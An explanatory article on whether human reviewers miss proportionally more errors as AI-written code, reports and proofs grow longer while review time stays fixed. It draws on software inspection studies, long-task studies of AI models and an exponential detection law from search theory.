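# Error detection in long AI outputs under a fixed review budget

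## The question and the quantities it needs

Reviewing AI-written work means reading a finished piece, such as a code change, a report or a mathematical proof, to find its errors before anyone relies on it. An AI system can easily make the piece longer, but the reviewer often has no more time to check it. The question is whether proportionally more errors then go unnoticed, and what the reviewer can do about it.

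Consider a software team that uses an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on its own once told what to build. The agent used to deliver changes of 1,000 lines. It now delivers changes of 2,000 lines, and the reviewer still has four hours for each. Suppose the shorter change contained 10 errors, of which the reviewer found 7 and missed 3. These numbers are illustrative and serve only to define the terms.

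### Errors, densities and hours

The code change is the *artifact*, the finished piece of work under review. An *error* is anything in the artifact that its owner would want corrected; software engineers often call this a "defect". *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, a 1976 IBM paper by Michael Fagan, defines an error somewhat more narrowly, as any condition that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from producing its specified results. Yet its sample error list includes both an introductory comment that needs expanding and an instruction that moves the wrong bytes of a date. A count of errors doesn't measure how much harm they do, so Fagan's inspectors also marked each one as major or minor.

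*Error density* is the number of errors actually present divided by the length, which is 10 per 1,000 lines for the shorter change. For a report, the unit might be a page or a factual claim. The *detection probability* is the chance that the review catches a given error, here 7 in 10, or 70%. The 3 errors it missed are *escaped errors*, which are still in the artifact after the review. The *found density* is the number of findings divided by the length, here 7 per 1,000 lines. It is usually the only density anyone can observe, since nobody has a list of the errors the reviewer missed.

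The *review budget* is the total reviewer time available for one artifact, here four hours. The *review rate* is the length read per hour. It is 250 lines for the shorter change and 500 for the longer one if the reviewer reads all of it. *Batch size* is the length that a reviewer reads in one sitting. With two sittings of two hours each, it is 500 lines for the shorter change and 1,000 for the longer one. Rate and batch size can vary independently. If the reviewer splits the longer change over four one-hour sittings, the batch size falls to 500 lines, but the rate is still twice that for the shorter change.

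### Three things "proportionally more" could mean

Suppose the longer change has the same error density, so it contains 20 errors. If the reviewer still catches 70% of them, 14 are caught and 6 escape. Doubling the length has doubled the number of escaped errors, which is the proportional outcome. A randomly chosen line is no more likely to contain an escaped error than before.

If reading faster makes the reviewer miss a larger share of the errors, they might find only 9 of the 20. (Nine is about what one gets if each extra minute per line catches the same share of the remaining errors.) Then 11 escape, so doubling the length has nearly quadrupled the number of escaped errors. If the errors are spread evenly through the change, reading at the old speed and stopping halfway would let even more escape. The reviewer would find 7 in the half they read and miss 13, which are the other 3 in that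 half and all 10 in the unread half.

The number of escaped errors can also grow by less than a factor of two. If the extra 1,000 lines are mostly routine code that the agent rarely gets wrong, the whole change might contain 13 errors instead of 20. A reviewer who still catches about 70% of them would find 9 and miss 4.

| Change | Errors present | Found | Escaped | Escaped per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
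| 1,000 lines | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2,000 lines, proportional | 20 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| 2,000 lines, more than proportional | 20 | 9 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 lines, less than proportional | 13 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

One identity covers every row:

escaped errors = length × error density × (1 − detection probability)

For the 1,000-line change, this gives 1,000 × (10 / 1,000) × 0.30 = 3 escaped errors. The ratio of escaped errors in a long artifact to those in a short one is the product of the ratios of their lengths, error densities and missed shares. Here the length ratio is 2, so whether escaped errors more or less than double depends on how the error density and the share the reviewer misses change. In the bad case above, the density stays the same and the missed share rises from 30% to 55%, so the ratio is 2 × 1 × (0.55 / 0.30), or about 3.7 (11 escaped errors against 3).

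So the first question is how error density changes with length. It could fall, as with the routine code, or rise, if the parts of a larger change depend on one another in ways that the agent gets wrong. A fall would have to be large to make up for hurried reading. With detection down to 45%, the longer change would need to contain about 11 errors instead of 20 to keep the number of missed errors at 6, which means its density would have to fall by almost half.

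Detection probability is the second unknown, and length can lower it. Under a fixed budget, a longer change leaves less time for each line. A long change may also be harder to review even with the same time per line, because the reviewer tires or because some errors are visible only when the reviewer compares two places 1,500 lines apart. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) complained about the size of some changes and the work of building up context around them. That work can use up part of the budget before the reviewer finds any errors.

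The third is whether the review budget grows. It acts through detection probability, so it is not a separate term in the identity. If the reviewer has eight hours for the 2,000 lines, the review rate returns to 250 lines an hour. If length does not lower detection in any other way, detection returns to 70% and 6 errors escape. Doubling the hours therefore, at best, keeps escapes proportional to length. A team that wants no more than the original 3 escapes has to catch 17 of the 20 errors, or 85%, which takes more time per line than it spent on the short change.

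### Why the review log cannot settle it

In the table, two of the 2,000-line changes produce the same log, with 9 errors found and a found density of 4.5 per 1,000 lines, but one still contains 11 errors and the other 4. A manager who sees found density drop from 7 to 4.5 therefore can't tell from the log whether the agent now writes cleaner code or the reviewer has started to skim.

An example in Fagan's paper shows how easily the density of errors found can be confused with the true density. The example ranks program modules, including Echo, with 4 errors in 128 lines, and Delta, with 3 in 195. Fagan reports these as error densities of 31 and 15 per 1,000 lines, but both figures count only the errors found. If the inspectors caught 80% of the errors in Echo and 40% of those in Delta, the true densities were nearly the same, about 39 and 38 per 1,000. Fagan was aware of this and said the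 ranking holds if the "error detection efficiency", his term for the percentage of existing errors that an inspection finds, is fairly constant. The same condition lets a reviewer estimate how many errors remain. At an efficiency of 50%, finding 10 errors in a module means that about 10 are left. A reviewer can no longer assume constant efficiency when artifacts get longer and review hours do not increase.

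Found density can be a fair measure of detection when the compared artifacts are alike. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on inspection experiments, covers 88 code inspections at the telecommunications company Lucent. The researchers used "observed defect density" to compare different numbers of reviewers and teams, and they randomly assigned each piece of code to an arrangement. Random assignment evens out the true densities on average, so a difference in found density would indicate a difference in the ability to detect defects. An ordinary software team can't assume the same when comparing long changes with short ones, because they may also differ in difficulty and purpose.

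The ambiguity affects current figures on AI-written code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured how many review comments people write per line of code in leading open-source AI projects. Code output had grown while the comment rate had fallen, and the rate was far lower for automated accounts. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as declining review attention, which is probably the better reading given how much more code these projects now produce. But the comment rate has the same defect as found density, because it would also fall if the code were cleaner or if automated reviewers took over routine remarks.

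### How far real teams resemble the example

Some do, although the typical change is much shorter than 2,000 lines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed code change; merging adds it to the product after approval.) From early 2025 to April 2026, the median size of a pull request rose from 35 to 61 lines. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. If those reviewers had kept the same hours and tried to read everything, each line would have received roughly 30% of the earlier time. This estimate is rough because multiplying the median size by the number of pull requests does not give the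 total number of lines. In practice, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

The company's records do not show an obvious rise in escaped errors. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be followed by a bug fix rather than a new feature from the same author. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show whether escaped errors grew in proportion to output or faster, because unnoticed errors lead to no revert or fix. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects and incidents.

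Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large multinational software company, where the median respondent spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Among those asked to compare with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 60% said they now encounter overly large changes more often, and 13% said less often. Similarly, 47% said they more often review less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said less often. These answers rely on memory, and people who feel rushed may still catch most errors, but the results suggest that for many reviewers, review time has not kept up with the work.

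AI-written changes are sometimes longer than other changes and sometimes shorter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request had 66 lines if it was AI-written and 41 otherwise. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that, in its sample, agents' changes touched fewer lines on average than human ones in every quarter of a project's development, though the agents' changes grew moderately over time. A reviewer should check the lengths in their own queue before assuming that the example applies.

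### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from software inspection, radiology, proofreading research and sampling theory. Studies of AI outputs from 2025 and 2026 add error rates and records of how teams now review. Very little of this work directly measures people reviewing long AI outputs, and Bodkin and colleagues write that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

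Much of the older data comes from software inspection, a formal procedure that Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s for finding errors in a finished design or piece of code. About four people, including a trained moderator, each study the material alone. They then meet, and a reader paraphrases the code aloud, covering every piece of logic, while the others look for errors. The moderator logs each error with its type and severity, and nobody tries to solve it during the meeting. Afterwards the programmer fixes the errors and the moderator checks the fixes. Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, insists that finding errors must be the meeting's only aim, because adding even one other objective makes a team worse at finding them.

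Hardly anyone reviews AI-written code this way. Newman and colleagues describe current code review as a lightweight alternative to inspection, in which one or more reviewers read the change and comment on particular lines. The slides on inspection experiments put a typical code inspection at 300 to 350 lines and 20 person-hours, not counting repairs. At that pace, a 2,000-line change would take roughly 115 to 135 person-hours, and the reviewer in the example has four hours. Detection figures from inspections are therefore a poor guide to how many errors that reviewer will catch. They are more useful for judging whether detection rises or falls when people read faster or take on more at once.

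*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the few direct tests of output length, used very short texts. It gave 24 participants 15 reasoning problems, each with an AI-generated answer of 42 to 150 words, and asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the answers to measure the share caught. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of short faulty answers, 54% of medium ones and 31% of long ones. These estimates suggest that detection does not simply fall as text gets longer, but each length group had only two or three faulty answers, so one unusually easy problem could have produced the peak, and the uncertainty ranges for medium and long answers overlap. Judging one conclusion at the end of a paragraph is also a different task from searching 2,000 lines for an unknown number of errors.

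## Estimating how many errors a long AI output contains

A reviewer can estimate the number of errors in an output before reading it by multiplying its length by the error density of similar work. If an agent's earlier reports had one error every five pages, a new 40-page report probably has about eight. This works only if error density is the same at the new length. Several research groups have tested this on tasks whose answers they could check independently, and the results seem to depend on whether later parts of an output build on earlier ones.

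### Long outputs are rarely clean even at constant density

Suppose an agent gets one step in 1,000 wrong, where a step is any small unit of work, such as a calculation or a factual claim. If the mistakes are independent, a 100-step output has no errors with probability 0.999^100, or 90.5%. For a 1,000-step output, the probability is 36.8%. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the expected number of errors grows in proportion to length.

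| Steps | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

The chance of a run without mistakes falls much faster with a less accurate agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake.

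Lower success on longer tasks therefore doesn't prove that error density rises with length. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests AI models on writing code that simulates 3D scenes, found that GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 execution steps were roughly one-fifth of its scores on short sequences. A constant loss of 12% to 15% of the score at each step would produce a drop of about the same size.

### What success rates on longer tasks can show

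Much of the debate about long tasks uses data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, where length is the time a person needs for the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human time fits these data reasonably well. Under this model, doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks completes a quarter of the two-hour ones. Ord explained this pattern by proposing that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task.

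A constant failure rate did not fit the data perfectly. It implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the 80% length was a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length. Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, citing an analysis in which Gus Hamilton let the failure rate change during a task and found that it declined for every model.

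A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall with length, even if the rate is constant within every task and the later parts are no safer than the early parts. Suppose half of the tasks have one fatal error per 10,000 steps and the other half have one per 100. At 100 steps, the agent completes 99.0% of the easy tasks and 36.6% of the hard ones, an average of 67.8%. Squaring that average predicts 46.0% success at 200 steps. The actual figure is 55.7%, because the agent still completes most of the easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

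*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can't even rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If each task has its own constant failure rate, attempting it twice is like attempting a task twice as long, so the share of tasks on which both attempts succeed should equal the single-attempt success rate at double the length (both are 55.7% in the example above). If the failure rate rises within tasks, single-attempt success falls to that level before the length has doubled.

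Zhao finds no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the rate falls. In the older of two data releases, the runs suggest that it rises for the five most capable models. The newer release is less clear, and none of the ten most capable models shows a rise when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. Even where the rate appears to rise, long tasks may be harder per minute of human time, and these data can't distinguish that from a real rise in the rate.

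A reviewer can't calculate error density from any of this, because a failed task may contain one error or fifty, a successful task may still contain some, and human time doesn't measure the length of the output. Measuring density requires scoring individual claims or steps.

### Long answers made of separate facts

Researchers have scored factual text claim by claim since at least 2023, when FActScore split AI-written biographies into short statements and checked each against Wikipedia. That work suggested that later statements were wrong more often, but it didn't control the length of the answer.

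Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how the error rate changes with length in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for texts of 100 to 500 words on the same subjects and checked every claim against Wikipedia and then Google. Counting unsupported claims as errors, the error rate in biographies of 183 people rose from about 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the 500-word texts contained eight to nine times as many errors as the 100-word texts.

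So error density rose, though not by much for a fivefold increase in length. In the biographies, more than half of the rise came between 100 and 200 words. The automatic checker is a weakness because it disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of a test set of claims, which is more than the error share it was measuring. It also counted claims as false when it found no support for them. Longer texts probably include more obscure details that are hard to look up, so the checker could account for part of the measured rise.

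Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible causes on the biographies. The first was that early mistakes lead to later ones. They made the first sentence of each biography false and let the model continue. The share of supported claims in the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and the share across all later sentences was slightly higher than without the change. They also found that an unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, but this effect disappeared after one claim.

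The second was that the model becomes less accurate as the preceding text grows. They had the model write a section on the person's early life and then 200 words on the person's career, and scored only the career section. Its accuracy stayed between 92.3% and 92.5% whether the first section had 100 words or about 400.

The third explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. When the model wrote 400 words on early life and, separately, 400 words on career, 86.0% of the claims had support. When it could divide each 400-word text between the two topics, 88.3% did. The other pairs of topics gave similar differences. This makes running out of reliable facts the best-supported explanation, at least for a model writing short biographies without looking anything up. An agent that searches the web can find more facts as it writes, so this may not raise its error density.

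Other studies of long answers mostly find that later text is less accurate, but some disagree about the cause. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that unfaithful statements concentrate towards the end of summaries of long documents, for example in 800-word summaries. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that the share of false claims rises roughly linearly from the start to the end of a response. It tested small Qwen3 models and scored them against a larger Qwen3 model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with an independent source.

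*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) used questions with exactly checkable answers and also found higher accuracy early in a response. It varied how many of the earlier statements were correct and concluded that later correctness depends on them. Length had a separate effect, which appeared early and then levelled off. The dependence on earlier statements conflicts with the biography experiment on early mistakes, probably because a wrong birth date has little bearing on which films an actor made, whereas many other texts use earlier results to derive later ones.

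Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced the errors in final reports written by a system of several cooperating agents. They found that 84.7% originated with the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, so at most about 15% could have been inherited from the other agents' earlier work. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were made-up content and the rest were citation mistakes.

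### Long executions in which steps depend on each other

Code, data analysis and proofs are more like a long calculation than a biography. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied a very simple calculation of this kind. The researchers gave a model a long list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even when the total was already wrong, so the results show error density and not just when the first mistake occurred.

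Error density rose as the run went on. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy per turn then fell. Within 15 turns, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more errors they put into the history, the further accuracy fell. Length alone barely affected models with over 200 billion parameters, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

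The effect of earlier errors disappeared in "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which was 2,176 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were equally likely at every step, these results would imply roughly one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These were leading models in 2025, and the task is far simpler than real work.

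Thinking models don't always keep a constant error density, though. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, Grok 4 and three other models repetitive tasks, such as shifting every letter of a string by one or adding long numbers, without letting them run code. They measured how often the complete answer was correct. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than it would at a constant error rate. Mixing easy and hard problems can't explain this, since it makes the decline slower. The length at which accuracy collapsed ranged from 7 to 344 positions. But longer problems also had longer inputs, so output length may not be the only cause. Scores for whole answers also don't show where in an answer the errors were.

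In a more recent experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored different kinds of error separately. Qwen3-8B, a small model run without thinking, processed 400 ledger records one by one. At each step it had to update a counter, add two numbers and report whether it had seen the record's code before.

- The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.
- Errors in processing the current record, such as a wrong sum, stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% of steps, although the data allow for a moderate increase.
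- Errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

In most of the late duplicate errors, the model either missed a repeat from 150 or 300 steps earlier or reported a new code as already seen. It made the second kind of error once before step 200 and 39 times after. It did not get worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, so the rise came from comparing the current record with a growing number of earlier ones. In a long code change, this would suggest that the density of inconsistencies with earlier parts rises more than that of local slips, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

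Error density can depend heavily on what one counts. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs and rarely recovered, so 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong counter. The density is very high if one counts every wrong line, but low if one counts only the steps where the counter first went wrong. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, the largest category of long-horizon error was turns that are correct in themselves but use a wrong result from an earlier turn. A reviewer who corrects the earlier result may be able to repair all the results that depend on it at once.

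*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simple model that helps explain why error density might rise and then level off. An agent's work is either clean or contaminated by an error. At each step, clean work becomes contaminated with probability q, and the agent notices and repairs contaminated work with probability r. (The full model also allows irreversible failure, which this version omits.) The share of contaminated steps then approaches q / (q + r). With q at 1% and r at 10%, the share is about 6% after 10 steps and never exceeds 9.1%. Without repair, it reaches 63% after 100 steps and keeps rising. An agent that runs tests and acts on the results is closer to the case with repair, so its later work need not be much worse than its earlier work.

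Errors may also be spread unevenly through an output. *LEAD* (2026) found that models solving long puzzles made almost no errors on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few hard ones. The hard steps often differed between models. If real work is similar, doubling an output's length adds many errors only when it adds more hard steps.

### Padding, difficulty and other reasons for length

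An output can also be longer because it contains more text that is rarely wrong. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert answers to legal questions averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. The extra text was largely headings, background and explanations of undisputed points. If a 1,000-word answer has five errors and the model adds 1,000 words without a mistake, the error density halves but the number of errors stays at five. The padding can also make the answer harder to check because it takes time to read.

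Self-correction can also lower error density, but a longer run does not necessarily produce a longer output. When *Odysseys* (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.6's limit on hard web tasks from 100 steps to 200, the share of tasks it completed perfectly rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. Its efficiency was about the same under both limits, so there was no sign of it getting worse after 100 steps. The agent may spend the extra steps finishing or checking its work, and the result it delivers could be short.

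Harder questions often lead to longer answers, so simple comparisons of length and accuracy are misleading. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that a model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. Length may cause mistakes, or the model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. But when *Legal Research Bench* compared models with each other, those that wrote longer answers were usually more accurate, apparently because they were more capable. Models also differ in how much they write for the same task. In *LifeSearch* (2026), answers averaged 23,679 characters from GPT-5.6 Sol and 12,264 from Claude Opus 5. Switching models may therefore change the length of the output, the density of errors and the difficulty of the remaining errors at once.

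Assigning length at random avoids part of the problem and can reverse the result. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) randomly varied whether models were told to reason at greater length. On questions with genuinely uncertain answers, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points, though the effect was inconclusive in the two frontier models. When the analysis instead used the number of reasoning steps the models actually took, more steps were associated with higher accuracy. Reasoning steps are not finished text, but comparing the long and short outputs in an archive can mislead reviewers in the same way.

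Asking a model for a certain length also changes what it writes about. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt that specified length and structure lowered the hallucination rate from 83.6% to 12.3% in one model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. The biography experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when a user asks for more words, but weaker evidence about outputs that are long because the task is large.

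### Defects in large modules and issues per pull request

Software researchers have compared defect density with size for decades, usually for modules, the files or classes that make up a program. *Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness* (Syer, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier work by Koru and colleagues that found fewer defects per line in larger modules. In the Mozilla project, modules about 2.7 times as large (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) had a 44% higher rate of defect fixes. By that relationship, a module twice as long has about 29% more fixes, or 36% fewer per line. If the same held for AI-written code and a change had 10 errors, one twice as long would have about 13.

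There are reasons not to rely on this decline. Older studies had found a U-shaped relationship, with the lowest density in medium-sized modules, and critics argued that small modules have artificially high density because they have so few lines (one defect in a 10-line file is 100 per 1,000 lines). Syer and colleagues also point out that the data usually record when someone fixed a defect, not when someone introduced it. If large modules get less testing and review per line, more of their defects may stay hidden, which would lower their found density. Some of the decline may still be real, for example because large modules contain much routine code. But a module that people have edited for years is quite different from a long change that an agent wrote in an afternoon, so the decline may not apply to AI output.

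Counts per pull request are even less informative about density, because they don't account for size. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 pull requests with signs of AI co-authorship to 150 without. It reported 10.83 issues per AI pull request, about 1.7 times the 6.45 per human one. The issues ranged from security flaws to formatting and naming. CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool.

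Whether the AI-written code had more issues per line depends on how long the pull requests were. If CodeRabbit's AI and human pull requests had averaged 66 and 41 lines, the medians at the company that He and colleagues studied, the AI-written code would have had 164 issues per 1,000 lines and the human code 157, which is practically no difference. If the AI pull requests were shorter than the human ones, as in the other sample of agents' changes described earlier, the AI-written code would have had more than 1.7 times as many issues per line. CodeRabbit's count can still help someone estimate how many issues to expect per pull request.

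### Measuring density on past outputs

Published error rates are at best a starting point for an estimate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects several for AI-written research reports. On one benchmark, the share of citations whose source supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, the best system scored 68% for factual accuracy. These scores measure different things on different tasks, and a claim with a bad citation can still be true. Reviewers will usually get a better estimate by measuring the error density of their own agent's past work.

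1. Choose past outputs from the same model and setup, on the same kind of task and of about the same length as the new one. Pick them at random, because the ones people remember are often those that went wrong.

2. Decide what to count before starting. The unit could be a claim, a page or 1,000 lines. If one wrong number spoils ten later results, count it as one error and note the ten places it affects.

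3. Audit each output completely, without the usual time limit. For reports, this means checking claims that have no citation too. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) labels each statement right, wrong or unknown, which keeps claims that nobody could verify separate from actual errors. A second person should repeat part of the audit, since any missed errors make the density look too low.

4. Divide the total number of errors by the total length, and keep the count for each output and for each third of its length.

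Suppose the team audits five 40-page reports and finds 2, 3, 5, 6 and 14 errors. That is 30 errors in 200 pages, or 0.15 per page, so a new 40-page report should have about 6. The counts vary widely, though, so anything from 2 to 14 would be unsurprising.

If the new report has 80 pages and there are no audited reports of that length, assuming constant density gives an estimate of 12 errors. The counts by thirds help to check that assumption. Suppose the five reports had a total of 7 errors in their first thirds, 10 in their middle thirds and 13 in their last thirds. The last thirds then had about 0.2 errors per page, and if the additional 40 pages are equally bad, the estimate rises to about 14. With so few errors, the difference between 7 and 13 could easily be chance, so it is safest to plan for both estimates and audit the first few long reports in full.

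Such audits are slow. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that a single AI-written research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that checking one difficult claim can take even a specialist hours. Using an AI system as the auditor takes less human time, but *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that AI judges were about 4 to 13 percentage points less accurate at labelling steps in the longest quarter of agent runs. A person should therefore check some of the AI auditor's labels, especially in long outputs, before the team uses the resulting error density. The team should also repeat the audit when it changes the model or the instructions, because either can change the error density.

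## Calculating what a fixed review budget leaves undetected

A reviewer who has estimated how many errors an artifact contains still needs to know what share of them the review will miss. When review hours are fixed, that share rises with the artifact's length. Search theory, the mathematics used to plan rescue searches at sea, has a simple formula for how fast it rises.

### The exponential detection law

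The formula goes back to the mathematician B. O. Koopman in 1946. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives it from three assumptions. The lost object doesn't move and is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area. The searcher's path is random, so the locations of separate stretches are independent. The searcher always notices the object within a certain distance and never beyond it.

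In a review, the search area is an artifact of *L* lines and the object is a single error. Suppose the reviewer has time to examine *a* lines properly. Divide that time into *n* short looks of *a*/*n* lines each, and let every look land at a random place. One look has a chance of a/(nL) of including the error, so the chance that all *n* looks miss it is

(1 − a/(nL))^n

If *a* equals *L*, ten looks miss the error 34.9% of the time and a hundred looks miss it 36.6% of the time. As the looks become shorter and more numerous, the figure approaches e^(−1), or 36.8%. For other values of *a* and *L*, the same step gives the exponential detection law:

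chance of missing an error = e^(−a/L)

The *covered length*, *a*, is the number of lines the reviewer has time to examine once. When the artifact is exactly that long, the reviewer catches about 63% of the errors, because checking lines at random means examining some repeatedly and missing others. The covered length is proportional to the review budget, so a reviewer who can properly examine 100 lines an hour has a covered length of 400 lines in four hours.

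The third assumption matters least because, according to the Coast Guard document, the result depends only on how much the searcher effectively sweeps. A reviewer who notices half of what they look at follows the same curve with half the covered length. Independence matters more, and Koopman (1956) based his methods in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* on it, treating separate glimpses as essentially independent trials. For a reviewer, this means that missing an error on one look doesn't make them more likely to miss it on the next.

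*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) applies the same curve to people checking AI output and shows that splitting the effort into several equal rounds does not change the total chance of detection. If detection follows this curve, four one-hour sittings give the same chance of catching an error as one four-hour sitting. Small batches can therefore help only by changing the length of output covered.

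The law also explains the 11 errors missed in the opening example's hurried review of 2,000 lines. The missed share of 30% at 1,000 lines implies a covered length of about 1,200 lines, or 300 for each of the four hours. At 2,000 lines, the missed share is then e^(−0.6), or 55%. The covered length isn't needed if the old missed share is known, because when the time per line falls to a fraction *f* of what it was, the new missed share is the old one raised to the power *f*. Here *f* is 0.5, so the missed share is 0.30^0.5, again 55%.

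Experiments support the law for people looking for visible objects. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) describes an experiment by Krendel and Wodinsky in which trained observers looked for a small bright spot on a plain background, and their search times followed an exponential distribution. Search times were also approximately exponential for trained soldiers looking for military targets in rural scenes. However, a reviewer can look straight at an error in a program's logic without recognizing it. The law is therefore a reasonable first model for review, but its assumptions need checking one by one.

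### Escaped errors at each length

With *d* as the error density, the expected number of escaped errors is

U = d × L × e^(−a/L)

The table uses a density of 5 errors per 1,000 lines and a covered length of 400 lines.

| Lines | Errors present | Found | Escaped | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| 800 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,600 | 8 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
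| 3,200 | 16 | 1.9 | 14.1 | 1.125 |

When the artifact grows 16-fold, from 200 lines to 3,200, the number of escaped errors grows about 100-fold, while the number found barely doubles. The number found can never exceed *d* × *a*, which is 2 here, because the reviewer's fixed budget is enough to properly examine only 400 lines' worth of material, which contains 2 errors on average. In a very long artifact, the looks hardly ever overlap, so the number found gets close to that limit. For the reviewer with a covered length of 1,200 lines and a density of 10 per 1,000, the limit is 12 errors, whether the agent delivers 10,000 lines or 100,000.

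These are averages. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* assumes that the number of defects along a search line follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events. On that assumption, the chance that no error goes undetected is e^(−U), which is 87% for the 200-line artifact, 48% for 400 lines and 9% for 800 lines.

The last column of the table shows the elasticity of escaped errors with respect to length, which is the percentage by which they increase when the length increases by 1%. To derive it, take the logarithm of the escape formula:

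ln U = ln d + ln L − a/L

Differentiating with respect to ln L gives 1 from the second term and a/L from the third, so

elasticity = 1 + a/L

An elasticity of 1 would mean that escaped errors grow in proportion to length. Under the law they always grow faster than that, because a/L is positive. The difference is largest when the shorter artifact was reviewed thoroughly. Going from 200 to 400 lines multiplies the escaped errors by 5.4, because the 200-line artifact had almost none. Going from 1,600 to 3,200 lines multiplies them by only 2.3, because the reviewer already misses 78% of the errors at 1,600 lines and that share can't rise much further.

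Doubling change length from very short to medium should therefore increase escaped errors by a larger proportion than doubling it from long to very long. The absolute increase is smaller, however, at 0.6 escaped errors compared with 7.9.

### Orderly reading and other detection curves

Since people don't review code by looking at random lines, suppose the reviewer starts at the top, catches every error in the lines they read, and stops when time runs out. They miss nothing in the artifacts of 200 and 400 lines, and they miss 2, 6 and 14 errors in the three longer ones. The Coast Guard treats this kind of search as the best case and random search as a lower bound for organized searches. *Predicting search performance for multiple targets* and NASA's *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets* use similar extremes in their models of visual search.

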